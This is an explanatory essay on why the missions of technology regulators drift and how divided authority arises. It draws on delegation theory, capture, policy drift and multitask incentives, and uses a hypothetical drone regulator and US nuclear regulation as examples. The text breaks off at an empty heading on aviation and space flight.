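# Mandate drift and split authority in regulators of emerging technologies

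## What are mandate drift and split authority?

A regulator is a public body that a legislature sets up to oversee an industry or activity. Its legal powers over the firms and people involved may include licensing, inspecting and fining them, writing rules for them and, in some industries, controlling their prices. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, counts around 90 such bodies in Britain, in fields as varied as banking, water, aviation and universities.

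A regulator's mandate is the set of duties, objectives and powers that its statute gives it. Mandate drift is a change over time in what the regulator pursues in practice, whether or not the statute changes. Authority is split when two or more public bodies divide oversight of the same activity. Both are especially likely with new technologies, because legislators write laws around the products they know, and a new product often falls within several regulators' fields.

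### What a legislature hands over

Stuart Hudson, who had worked at the British energy and competition regulators, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that governments normally give decisions to officials whom voters cannot remove in order to keep policy stable over the long term and to protect decisions from companies that lobby ministers. Stability matters for water and energy networks because a firm that lays a pipe recovers the cost over decades, and it will hesitate to lay one if a minister can cut its prices before the next election. So when Britain privatised its utilities in the 1980s and 1990s, it created economic regulators to control prices and service where competition is weak.

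The Regulatory Policy Institute's *Reform, Cohabitation, Intervention and Independent Regulation* traces these arguments further back, to American disputes over railway regulation at the end of the nineteenth century. Supporters of independent commissions wanted experts who could respond to a complicated industry more flexibly than a fixed statute and the courts could. Opponents feared that a commission with wide discretion would impose its own views on industry and, over time, dilute what legislators had intended, which amounts to mandate drift.

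Statutes give regulators several kinds of instruction. A duty is something the regulator must do. An objective is an outcome it must try to bring about, and a power is a means it may use to achieve it. A "have regard" duty is weaker, because the regulator must consider a matter when it makes decisions but need not achieve any particular outcome. Britain's Growth Duty, for example, requires many regulators to have regard to the desirability of economic growth.

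Some statutes also rank their aims. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, has the primary objectives of keeping firms sound and protecting insurance policyholders. It need pursue its secondary objectives, competition and international competitiveness, only as far as it reasonably can while advancing the primary ones. Other statutes set no order of priority. The Office for Students, which regulates English universities, received a string of general "have regard" duties. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee thought this left it largely free to choose what to work on.

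Independence, meaning a regulator's legal and practical protection from direction by politicians or industry, also has several parts. American lawyers often use the word for just one of them, a rule that the president may dismiss an agency's head only for stated causes. In *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, Gersen (2013) argues that independence is a bundle of protections, using the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as his example. The 2010 Act that created the Bureau gave its director a five-year term and allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Bureau's money came from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, so congressional appropriations committees could not cut its budget. The Federal Reserve's board housed the Bureau but could not intervene in its cases, choose its staff or review its rules. The Supreme Court struck down the removal clause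 in 2020 but left the other protections in place, which seems to support Gersen's argument.

Appointments also affect how independently a regulator acts. British ministers choose the boards and chairs of many regulators, and delays in choosing them have left some boards struggling to reach a quorum. A formally independent regulator can therefore still hesitate to act. Julia Black, a law professor who gave evidence to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, described independence as a matter of culture and behaviour as much as of formal powers.

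### Four routes of drift

Suppose a country sets up a Drone Authority. Its statute gives it one duty, to protect people on the ground from injury by delivery drones, and the powers to license operators, inspect fleets and ground unsafe aircraft. Ministers appoint its chair for five years.

The legislature can change the Authority's course by adding duties. Parcel companies complain that a licence takes twenty weeks, so legislators tell the Authority to have regard to economic growth. Two years later the residents of remote islands want medicines by air, so legislators add a duty concerning rural access, and later one concerning noise. Nobody has voted for less safety, but the same inspectors now serve four aims, and the statute does not rank them. Lord Tyrie, a former chair of Britain's competition regulator, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that with too many objectives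 "cherry-picking is inevitable". Gareth Davies, who heads the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, answered that balancing competing objectives is simply what regulators do. He is surely right that some balancing is unavoidable, but if legislators do not decide how much weight each aim gets, the Authority's staff must.

Ministers can also influence a regulator without changing the law. Each spring the transport minister sends the Drone Authority a letter setting out the government's priorities, and this year the minister asks it to issue licences within eight weeks. The chair, whose term is about to end and who would like another, moves thirty inspectors from crash investigation to licensing. British ministers send many regulators similar public letters or policy statements. The competition regulator takes its letter into account but makes the final decision itself. Publishing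 these documents lets outsiders see the pressure, but they don't always make the government's priorities clear. Water UK, which represents the water companies, complained that the government's statement for Ofwat, their economic regulator, gave no guidance on which of several competing goals should take priority.

Sometimes an agency changes its own mandate by reinterpreting its statute. The Drone Authority's lawyers conclude that "injury" includes the distress of being filmed in one's garden, and it starts writing rules about cameras. The Regulatory Review's *Institutional Gridlock* (2020) gives two real cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reinterpreted the Clean Air Act, a law focused on localised pollution, as authority to limit greenhouse gases, and the Federal Communications Commission fitted its "open internet" order into a statutory scheme that Congress had not revised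 since 1996. Agencies can also reinterpret a mandate to shrink it. In *Old Statutes, New Problems*, Freeman and Spence (2014) found agencies deliberately narrowing their own reach where an old statute fitted a new problem badly, taking into account the courts and their political overseers.

Finally, a mandate can drift without anyone deciding to change it. The Drone Authority's statute defines a drone as an aircraft under a remote pilot's control. As operators replace pilots with software, the Authority examines pilots as carefully as before, but its examinations cover fewer flights each year. Unchanged wording can also come to cover far more than legislators expected. American food law barred regulators from approving additives that "induce cancer", and later science found at least a minimal cancer risk in many popular additives. Freeman and Spence cite regulators' long struggle to apply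 that clause as one of several cases in which a statute no longer fit the facts.

Terms in this field are used inconsistently. The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen have the most careful set of terms for gradual change in institutions. They use "layering" for adding new rules to old ones and "conversion" for using existing rules for new purposes. They reserve "drift" for cases where the rules stay the same but outside conditions change their effect, so their definition covers only the pilotless-drone case. In American political science, "bureaucratic drift" means the gap between what a legislature intended and what an agency does. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Regulatory Drift* defines "regulatory drift" as a passive style of regulation that relies too heavily on the status quo. The broad sense of mandate drift includes all four routes because firms and citizens face much the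 same difficulty in each, which is that the regulator's conduct no longer matches what they would expect from its founding statute.

### Ways of dividing authority

When authority is split, an overlap is a matter over which more than one regulator has authority, and a gap is a matter over which no regulator has authority, or believes it has. According to Gersen, a legislature dividing a field between two agencies makes two separate choices: whether the agencies share any authority, and whether they cover the whole field between them. These choices produce four possible schemes, one of which has both faults, an overlap and a gap. The table applies the four schemes to the Drone Authority and an older aviation regulator.

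| | No overlap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **No gap** | The Authority has every flight below 120 metres and the aviation regulator has the rest | The same line, but both make rules for flights near airports |
| **Gap** | The same line, but neither has authority over pilotless drones | Both make rules near airports, and neither has authority over pilotless drones |

The overlap near airports leaves an operator with two sets of rules. If one regulator sets a speed limit of 60 kilometres an hour and the other 40, the operator can obey the stricter rule, but it cannot know which regulator will investigate a crash or whose interpretation a court will prefer. A resident with a broken window may find that each office refers her to the other. Regulators fight over such boundaries. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes the US energy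 regulator and the US commodity futures regulator suing one another in federal court over which had jurisdiction.

Gaps are harder to see, because no regulator receives complaints about them. The pilotless drones fall outside the Drone Authority's statute, while the aviation regulator assumes that the Authority covers anything carrying parcels. The public may learn of this only after an accident. Operators gain some freedom, but they cannot tell which body will eventually regulate them or what it will require. The remedy depends on why the gap exists. If one regulator has authority but has misread its own statute, a meeting between the two may be enough. If no institution has a mandate, coordination may not solve the problem, and governments may have to create a regulator or extend the powers of an existing one, as the OECD's *Regulating for the future* points out about digital technology.

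Another problem arises when several bodies must each approve the same project. To open a depot, the drone operator needs a licence from the Authority, a noise permit from an environmental agency and planning consent from the city. The three bodies may regulate separate matters, yet any one of them can stop the project, and the last may refuse after the firm has paid for the other two approvals. Residents get three chances to object, but they may also lose a useful service without learning which office blocked it or whether safety was a reason. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, treat such approvals as the most severe kind of shared authority because each amounts to a veto. Their example is a power line across US federal land, which may need the consent of many regulators and land managers.

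Authority also divides between levels of government. If a state bans drones over schools while the national Authority licenses the same flights, the operator needs to know whether national law displaces the state's, which American lawyers call preemption. Sometimes both levels keep authority. Congress preserved California's ability to set its own vehicle emission standards, subject to the EPA's approval, and allowed other states to adopt California's standards. The Center for Progressive Reform's *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority* defends that overlap as a safety net against weak federal rules, but grants that it can raise costs for firms. The European Union usually sets common rules and leaves enforcement to member states. The OECD notes that three recent EU laws on digital services, digital markets and AI have all added regulatory mandates within member states. For AI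 supervision, Spain created a separate agency, whereas France and the Netherlands set up units inside their data protection authorities. A firm selling one product across the Union must therefore work out which agency is responsible in each country.

### Capture, reform and ordinary adaptation

A regulator's behaviour can change without drift, and drift is not always bad. Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Drift can lead to capture, as it would if the Drone Authority's only aim became issuing licences quickly, but it can also go against the industry, as with the camera rules, which no operator likes. Capture can also occur without any visible change of aims, when officials profess the same safety duty but enforce it leniently.

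Deliberate reform openly replaces old rules with new ones, which Mahoney and Thelen call "displacement". If legislators debate whether the Drone Authority should put rural deliveries ahead of limiting noise, vote that it should, and write that ranking into law, its mandate has changed without drifting. An accumulation of added duties is harder to classify, because the legislature voted for each duty but may never have voted for their combined effect. Freeman and Rossi observe that shared authority often builds up piece by piece in the same way, until no legislator would choose the whole arrangement again.

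Adaptation is the hardest to tell apart from mandate drift. If a new battery catches fire in a new way and the Drone Authority writes a rule about it, the facts are new but the purpose is the same. Agencies do this constantly. *Working with Statutes*, an interview study of US agency officials, portrays them as custodians of their laws who work out the details of programmes that elected politicians asked for. Freeman and Spence go further, arguing that when Congress is too divided to update a statute, the agency in charge of it is better placed than a court to do so and remains answerable to the president, Congress and the courts. The legal scholars Adler and Walker object that this uses the consent of a past coalition of voters for policies it may never have contemplated. A reply in The Regulatory Review counters that reinterpretation may let old law follow the preferences of current voters.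 The central disagreement is whether a legislature's inaction counts as consent. It sometimes does, but not when the legislature is deadlocked.

Regulators also don't have to stick to one narrow task. Lee (2019) notes in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* that scholars and regulators have long believed in a "core mission", but that this belief has no foundation in legal doctrine. A change in what a regulator does is therefore not a problem in itself. It is better to judge the change by whether someone accountable decided on it and whether an outsider can tell what the regulator now puts first. The battery rule clearly meets both conditions. The minister's letter is a harder case, because an accountable person did ask for quicker licences but nobody announced that crash investigations would suffer as a result. The case of the pilotless drones meets neither condition.

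### How drift and division feed each other

A regulator that takes on a new aim usually enters an area where another agency already has authority. When the Supreme Court held in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, it potentially gave the EPA authority over vehicles whose fuel economy the highway safety agency already regulated, since a car that burns less fuel also emits less carbon dioxide. Freeman and Rossi use the case to show how a court can create an overlap that the enacting Congress arguably never anticipated. The Drone Authority's camera rules create a similar overlap on a smaller scale, because the country already has a privacy commissioner.

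Split authority can also expand a regulator's mandate. Operators complain about two sets of camera rules, so the legislature orders the Authority to consult the commissioner and have regard to her guidance, which adds a fifth item to the Authority's list. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress left most of the existing US financial regulators in place and added the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, along with a council of regulators to watch for risks to the whole system. The Bureau must consult the banking regulators before it proposes a rule. As Gersen explains, two-thirds of the council can also set a Bureau rule aside if it would endanger the banking system or financial stability. The Bureau therefore has to consider bank soundness as well as consumer protection, because other agencies were already responsible for bank soundness.

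Such arrangements are hard to undo because agencies and the legislative committees that oversee them defend their territory. The Regulatory Policy Institute finds a similar pattern in Britain, where a crisis or a failing policy tends to produce a new agency or new duties for an old one. It also finds that the political commitment to independent regulation has itself increased the number of regulators.

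## Why does a regulator's mission change after it is created?

Scholars disagree mainly about who changes a regulator's mandate: its own officials, politicians who take office later, the regulated firms, or nobody in particular. The disagreement matters in practice because protecting a regulator from ministers will not help if the problem is an outdated statute.

### Breaking the original bargain

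In delegation theory, legislators hand decisions to officials to gain expertise and flexibility, but those officials may want something different from what the legislators wanted. The best-known version comes from Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, three American scholars who later wrote as McNollgast. Their 1989 paper, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, treated the rules that govern an agency as an agreement among legislators and the president, each of whom would later have reasons to break it.

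*The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast, 1999) distinguishes two ways an agency's policy can depart from the agreement reached by the coalition that enacted its law. In agency drift, officials adopt policies that are inconsistent with the agreement. In political drift, an elected politician with influence over the agency, such as a president who appoints its head, moves its policy away from the agreement. Many later writers call these bureaucratic drift and coalitional drift.

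To see how much discretion an agency has, suppose the imaginary Drone Authority decides how far drones must stay from houses. The legislature wants 60 metres, the president wants 40, and the statute reflects a compromise of 50. The Authority's chair wants 30. Each prefers a distance closer to their own ideal, and a new law needs the consent of both the legislature and the president.

If the chair orders 30 metres, her order will be overturned. The president prefers 40, so he will sign a bill restoring the compromise of 50, which is no further from his ideal than 30 is. If she orders 40, he will veto any correction, and she will have moved the rule 10 metres from the compromise. Any distance from 40 to 60 is similarly safe from reversal, because a change in either direction would displease either the legislature or the president.

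The size of that range depends on the politicians. Suppose two-thirds of legislators can override a veto, and the last vote they need belongs to a member who wants 45 metres. The safe range then runs from 45 to 60, and the chair settles for 45. If there is no override and a new president wants 20 metres, the range runs from 20 to 60, and the chair can order the 30 she wanted. McNollgast's *The Political Economy of Law* concludes that, in general, an agency can move freely between the most extreme positions among the politicians whose consent a new law needs. Bureaucratic drift should therefore be greatest when those politicians disagree most.

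Legislators can anticipate this and build protections into the statute. One is to let outsiders complain. Say a residents' group wants 50 metres and can ask a court to restore it, but a lawsuit is worth the cost only if the rule is more than 4 metres off. The chair will order 46 metres, because the group won't sue over a 4-metre difference. McNollgast calls this a "fire alarm", as opposed to a "police patrol", in which legislators look for problems themselves. Legislators can also choose who bears the burden of proof. American drug companies must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Under a 1976 law on toxic substances, the EPA instead had to prove that a chemical was hazardous, and McNollgast reports that it had regulated none of 50,000 chemicals under those provisions.

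In a commentary printed with the 1989 article, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out that an agency that answers closely to today's politicians will answer just as closely to tomorrow's. Suppose the legislature lets one of its committees rewrite the Authority's rules. While the legislators who made the compromise run that committee, the rule stays at 50 metres. Then an election produces a committee and a president who both want 20. The committee rewrites the rule, and the president vetoes the wider legislature's attempts to restore it. Suppose instead that the legislature gives the chair a fixed term and leaves her rules alone. She moves the rule to 40 at once and to 30 after the election, but no further, because 30 was always her preference.

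| | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| A committee can rewrite the Authority's rules | 50 metres | 20 metres |
| The chair has a fixed term and no committee can intervene | 40 metres | 30 metres |

The coalition that creates an agency has to decide whether it minds losing control to the agency more than losing it to a later coalition. It cannot rely on its successors' word, because promises between politicians are not legally binding (Shepsle 1999, *The political economy of state reform*). De Figueiredo (1997), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, summarises the usual prediction that politicians who fear losing power will insulate the agencies they create. Statutory deadlines, which *A Race for the Regs* examines, partly address the problem, since an agency ordered to write its rules within a year may finish while the coalition still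 holds office. Long procedures give legislators warning of what an agency plans, but they also give the next coalition time to impose its own preferences.

The history of the US Administrative Procedure Act, which sets basic rules for how federal agencies make decisions, fits the theory fairly well. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed a bill that would have put procedural restraints on his New Deal agencies. In 1946 Democrats in Congress joined in passing the Act by voice vote. McNollgast argues that after Roosevelt's death the Democrats expected to lose the presidency and wanted to "hard wire" their policies. They also trusted the courts to enforce the new procedures, since Democratic presidents had been appointing judges for 13 years. Lawyers, however, have often described the Act as an uncontroversial tidying-up of existing practice.

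Other evidence is less favourable. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a change in the fees that Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, pays physicians. The agency responded more to physicians who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. So the public comment process, at least, did not lead the agency to favour the people Congress had wanted to help.

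The theory also depends on what officials want, and scholars don't agree on what that is. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) found only mixed support for the common belief that agencies try to expand. For example, the EPA told the Supreme Court it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco before claiming that it could. An agency can also depart from a bargain by doing too little, which people are less likely to notice than doing too much.

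Shepsle helped identify coalitional drift, but he opposes sealing old bargains off from politics because a representative system loses legitimacy if elected leaders cannot respond to voters. Voters may see coalitional drift as the proper result of an election.

### When the law stands still

A mandate can also change while everyone keeps to the bargain. This possibility is central to research on gradual institutional change. In a chapter of *Beyond Continuity* (2005), edited by Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, the political scientist Jacob Hacker argued that American social programmes had undergone what he called policy drift, surviving in law while covering a shrinking share of the risks people faced.

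Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, illustrate policy drift with the US federal minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. Anyone who wants a lower minimum wage therefore only has to prevent an update. They argue that drift depends on how sensitive a rule's effects are to changing circumstances, whether its design encourages updating, and how easily opponents can block an update. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, consider drift ubiquitous in American politics because gridlock is so common.

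Laws about technology are especially sensitive to circumstances because they often describe a product when their purpose is broader. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a standard household appliance, so it imposed a royalty on equipment for making digital copies of music. But the tape recorders never caught on, and the Act's definition of a digital recording left out anything on a computer hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device, though it accepted that this would "effectively eviscerate" the law.

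A law's wording can also turn out to be too broad. In 1998 Congress banned technology for breaking the encryption on copyrighted works, with physical "black boxes" in mind. Pirates used free software instead. Courts applied the ban to computer code and even to web links, which raised questions about free speech that Congress had not anticipated.

Conversion, the use of an old rule for a new purpose, requires someone to act, though not necessarily the regulator. Hacker and colleagues describe how companies persuaded federal courts to apply the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, a law against business trusts, to trade unions. US prosecutors later charged people under a computer-crime law for breaking a website's terms of service, until courts interpreted the law more narrowly.

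Layering adds new rules to old ones. In 1969 Congress left the nuclear licensing statute in place but required every federal agency to assess the environmental effects of its projects. The nuclear regulator claimed an exemption and lost in court in 1971. Environmental groups then used the assessments to raise technical questions about reactor safety, and licensing slowed. McNollgast argues that these interventions raised costs so much that companies ordered no new plants between 1978 and 1995. That probably overstates the law's effect, since electricity demand was also growing more slowly and the Three Mile Island accident came in 1979. Still, the licensing process changed a great deal without anyone rewriting the regulator's own statute.

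These concepts describe change well but predict less than delegation theory does, because almost any change can be given one of these labels after it happens. The strict definition of policy drift requires that policymakers knew of alternatives and failed to update the rule because some group blocked them. The 1992 music law does not clearly meet this definition, since Congress seems simply to have guessed wrong about which product would succeed.

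Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, built a model that connects policy drift with delegation. To illustrate, suppose the drones are equally likely to become louder or quieter. If they become louder, a 50-metre rule will protect residents only as much as a 40-metre rule does now. If they become quieter, it will protect them as much as a 60-metre rule does now. Nobody can then change the law, because the president is content with the protection of 40 metres and vetoes a correction, while the legislature is content with that of 60 and will not pass one.

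Before they know how protection will drift, however, the president and the legislature both have a reason to delegate. If dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the level of protection and a person's ideal, the president's dissatisfaction under a fixed law will be either 0 or 400, with an average of 200. If an agency adjusts the rule to keep protection at 50, his dissatisfaction will be 100 for certain. The legislature's figures are the same, so both prefer the agency, even though they could never agree on a new statute later. The discretion that allows bureaucratic drift can therefore prevent policy drift if the agency's preferred level is close to 50. Callander and Krehbiel add that legislatures will seldom get the full benefit of delegating, because the members who control the agenda use the occasion to gain an advantage over the others.

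### Ageing and capture

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein attributed the change to age and described a life cycle with four stages. During gestation, reformers campaign for a regulator, often for many years. In its youth, the new commission pursues its mission vigorously, although the industry has more experience and better lawyers. Then the public loses interest. In maturity, the commission deals mostly with the firms it regulates and comes to share their view of what is reasonable. In old age, it mainly protects the industry's existing position.

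The economist George Stigler thought that regulators usually favoured the industry from the start. His 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* argued that industries seek out regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do alone, such as keeping out new competitors. A small industry with a lot at stake will organise to win such favours, while millions of consumers who each lose a little will not. Strictly speaking, this is not a theory of drift, since a regulator that an industry designed for itself has no public mission to drift from. If Stigler is right, enforcement should favour the industry from the first year, rather than begin firmly and soften over the decades as Bernstein's account implies.

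The US Consumer Product Safety Commission gives Stigler some support. Congress originally made it contract out the writing of its safety rules, on a budget that usually fell well short of the cost. Only groups willing to pay the difference took part, including some testing organisations sponsored by manufacturers. Consumer organisations also took part until 1981, when Congress required the Commission to give trade associations the chance to develop voluntary standards. McNollgast concludes that legislators who care mainly about one interest group can create a captured agency on purpose, and that agencies are not an independent source of capture.

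Capture theory has had more trouble explaining events since the 1970s. The United States opened airlines, trucking and telecommunications to competition. For airlines, Congress reversed the burden of proof, so that established carriers had to show that a new airline would reduce service on a route, whereas before the new airline had to show that the route needed it. Congress also introduced economy-wide health, safety and environmental rules. Spiller and Ferejohn (1992), in *The Economics and Politics of Administrative Law and Procedures*, point out that Stigler's approach struggles to explain either trend. Cleaner air benefits nearly everyone a little and costs a few industries a great deal, so on his reasoning those industries should have blocked the rules.

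One partial reply is that large chemical and textile firms may support environmental standards that hurt their smaller competitors more. Bendor and Moe (1985) describe another, from the economist Sam Peltzman, in whose model a regulator seeks votes from both business and consumers and so rarely gives one side everything. This model fits the facts better, but under it capture is a matter of degree and Bernstein's cycle is not inevitable.

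Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, describes an agency that fits the life-cycle theory less easily. The FDA dates from the early twentieth century, yet its control over new medicines grew in 1938 and again in 1962. The second expansion followed the discovery that thalidomide, a sedative that an FDA reviewer had refused to approve, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Carpenter argues that a reputation for protecting patients gave the FDA power over drug companies, and that its officials had to defend that reputation before scientists, doctors, Congress and the courts as well as the industry. Such an agency can become stricter as it ages. Greater strictness is not always good for patients, because approving a harmful drug damages officials' reputations more visibly than delaying a useful one for a long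 time.

### Scandal and blame

Blame avoidance could also explain the thalidomide case. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians work harder to avoid blame than to earn credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Morris Fiorina had already suggested, in a passage that McNollgast quotes, that legislators seeking re-election have reason to delegate and "let the agency take the blame".

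A legislator who adds a duty to a regulator's statute after a scandal bears little of the burden. The agency's staff do the work, firms bear much of the expense, and voters see a response. Few people would notice the money saved by removing the duty ten years later, but if an accident followed, opponents could blame the legislators who voted for removal. One would therefore expect duties to accumulate, with each added soon after a scandal and few ever removed. The Regulatory Policy Institute found roughly this pattern in Britain.

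A scandal can also reduce a regulator's work. After reports that the US tax authority had abused its powers, Congress shifted the burden of proof from taxpayers to the authority, which then had to drop some cases. Blame seems to explain the timing of such laws better than their content, which depends on whom the public sees as the victim. A proper test of this explanation would also have to include scandals after which legislators did nothing, but histories of regulation tend to leave those out.

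### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations overlap, but each should leave different traces in a regulator's records.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic drift | Policy moves towards officials' known preferences while the same politicians hold office | Policy changes only when new politicians arrive |
| Coalitional drift | Policy changes soon after elections or appointments, and changes back later | Policy stays the same through several changes of government |
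| Policy drift | Officials apply old rules as before, but the rules reach a smaller share of the activity, and bills to update them fail | Legislators update the statute regularly |
| Capture | Enforcement favours established firms over newcomers and the public | Rules grow stricter although the main firms oppose them |
| Scandal and blame | New duties follow scandals and are rarely repealed | Duties arrive at quiet times, or legislators remove them |

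The EPA's changing position on greenhouse gases seems to involve two kinds of drift. In 1998 the agency's general counsel concluded that the Clean Air Act covered carbon dioxide, and in 2003 a successor under a new president concluded that it did not. The statute and the agency were the same, so the reversal looks more like coalitional drift than bureaucratic drift. The question arose only because Congress had not updated an old law to address a newer problem, which is policy drift.

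Policy drift is a stronger explanation when technology changes fast. Officials, new politicians and captured regulators must act to change a mandate, whereas an outdated definition loses its effect if nobody acts. The faster a product changes, the sooner that happens. Within about seven years, the Audio Home Recording Act no longer covered the market it was written for. A 1967 treaty prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a missile that came down before completing a full circuit of the Earth. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on better wording until 1979.

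That missile is an example of a reaction to regulation, one of four features of new technologies that *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) identifies. The others are scarce early information, continuing change, and possible extreme harms or benefits. The paper mainly recommends reviewing and updating regulation regularly by default. LawAI sees a similar risk in laws that identify frontier AI by the computing power used to train it, because that measure may stop tracking what worried legislators. New products also lead to firms that profit from an outdated rule and will lobby to keep it.

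Rapid change does not rule out the other explanations. Officials who must decide how an old statute applies to each new product have more chances to follow their own preferences, and they may depend on the industry for technical knowledge. Comparing how a regulator treats old and new products can help distinguish between the explanations. If it is still strict with the old ones but the new ones escape regulation, the statute is probably out of date. If it has become lenient with both, capture is more likely.

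## What happens to a safety duty when a second goal is added?

A safety duty can weaken even when no firm has captured the regulator and its statute still fits the technology. Staff have limited time, so if politicians can see results on one goal more easily than on another, staff will tend to work on the more visible goal. Economists call this a multitask problem, and it is a particular worry for regulators with a dual mandate, which must both police an industry and promote it or raise revenue from it.

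### The multitask model

The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure each only imperfectly. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but barely measure curiosity, so a teacher paid this way has a reason to drop whatever the test leaves out.

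In the model, a worker's pay depends on measured results, which equal true results plus random error. The employer sets the rate of pay, *a*, per unit of measured result. A higher rate draws more effort but also makes the worker's income depend more on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. For a single task, this compensation is ½*ra*²σ², where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error. If a task is hard to measure, σ² is large and the employer can afford only a low rate.

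When a worker has one task that is easy to measure and another that is hard to measure, paying a high rate for results on the first draws effort away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer should therefore reward the easily measured task less than if it were the worker's only task, and that a flat wage is sometimes best. The employer can also give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person and the rest to another.

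Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the model to American agencies by treating Congress as the employer. Officials seldom earn bonuses, but Congress can change an agency's budget or jurisdiction and summon its head to an unpleasant hearing, and a president can dismiss appointees. Biber grants that these rewards and punishments are cruder than pay and take up politicians' time, but they still depend on what politicians can observe. He concludes that an agency will underperform on a goal that is hard to measure if work on it interferes with a goal that is easy to measure. This can happen even if the officials share Congress's aims, because Congress cannot be sure that they do and must judge them by visible results.

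To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the imaginary Drone Authority has 100 units of staff time, and its output on each goal is the square root of the time it spends on that goal. Each extra unit then achieves less than the one before. If safety is its only goal, its safety output is √100, or 10.

The legislature now adds a duty to issue licences quickly. If both goals carry equal weight, the chair chooses the time for safety, *s*, that maximises √*s* + √(100 − *s*). The best choice is an even split, and safety output falls to √50, about 7.1. But the minister can count licences every month, and cannot count the crashes that inspectors prevented. If safety results therefore count at half weight, the chair maximises ½√*s* + √(100 − *s*). At the best split, moving another hour between the goals brings no gain, which requires √(100 − *s*) = 2√*s*, and so *s* = 20.

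| The Authority's goals | Time on safety and licensing | Safety output | Licensing output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 100 and 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Both, at equal weight | 50 and 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Both, with safety at half weight | 20 and 80 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

The drop from 10 to 7.1 comes from sharing staff between the two goals, and doubling the budget would reverse it. The further drop to 4.5 comes from safety being hard to see, and is much more expensive to reverse. If only a fifth of staff time goes to safety, the Authority needs a budget of 500 units to bring its safety output back to 10.

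Protection against rare disasters is especially hard to see. If lax inspection doubles the yearly chance of a major accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, the chance of getting through ten years without one falls only from about 90% to 82%. The minister can therefore learn very little about the quality of inspection from a clean record.

*The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) reached a gloomier result by considering officials' careers. Officials work hard partly to build a reputation, and having several missions weakens that incentive because outsiders find it harder to infer ability from results. The incentive is weaker still when missions are "fuzzy", so that outsiders don't know which of them the agency is pursuing. In the Drone Authority example, total effort stays at 100 and only the split between safety and licensing changes. If incentives weaken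 this way, total effort also falls, and licensing may suffer along with safety.

### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and licensing it. It took a specialist to judge a reactor's safety margins, but not to count new reactors. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a study of regulators with more than one purpose, recounts how critics in the 1960s and early 1970s increasingly argued that the AEC's safety programmes were too weak to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. The AEC kept both duties until 1974, when Congress gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to a separate agency. After the Fukushima meltdown of 2011, Japan's government similarly took nuclear safety away from the ministry that promoted nuclear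 power.

Splitting the AEC did not immediately change how the American regulator behaved. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, and that the agency was preoccupied with licensing plants. The NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, who seem to have kept some of their old habits. It became much more demanding after the accident, although its basic safety duty had not changed. This fits the multitask model, since the accident made poor safety visible to everyone, but it also means that the 1974 Act was not the only cause of the stricter regulation that followed.

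In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress ordered the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include efficient licensing that does not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The commissioners adopted a new statement in January 2025. In May 2025 President Trump went further in an executive order, telling the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. A month later he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a reason.

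None of this recreates the AEC, because the NRC does not develop reactors and, in 2026, the Atomic Energy Act still requires it to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety. A duty to be efficient is also narrower than a duty to promote nuclear power. Still, an 18-month deadline lets politicians measure speed exactly, and they have no equally exact measure of the quality of a safety review. In December 2025, well ahead of the original schedule, NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of a reactor that the company TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The completion date is easy to check, but it is much harder to know whether another year of review would have found a fault, and perhaps there was none to find.

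### Aviation and space flight

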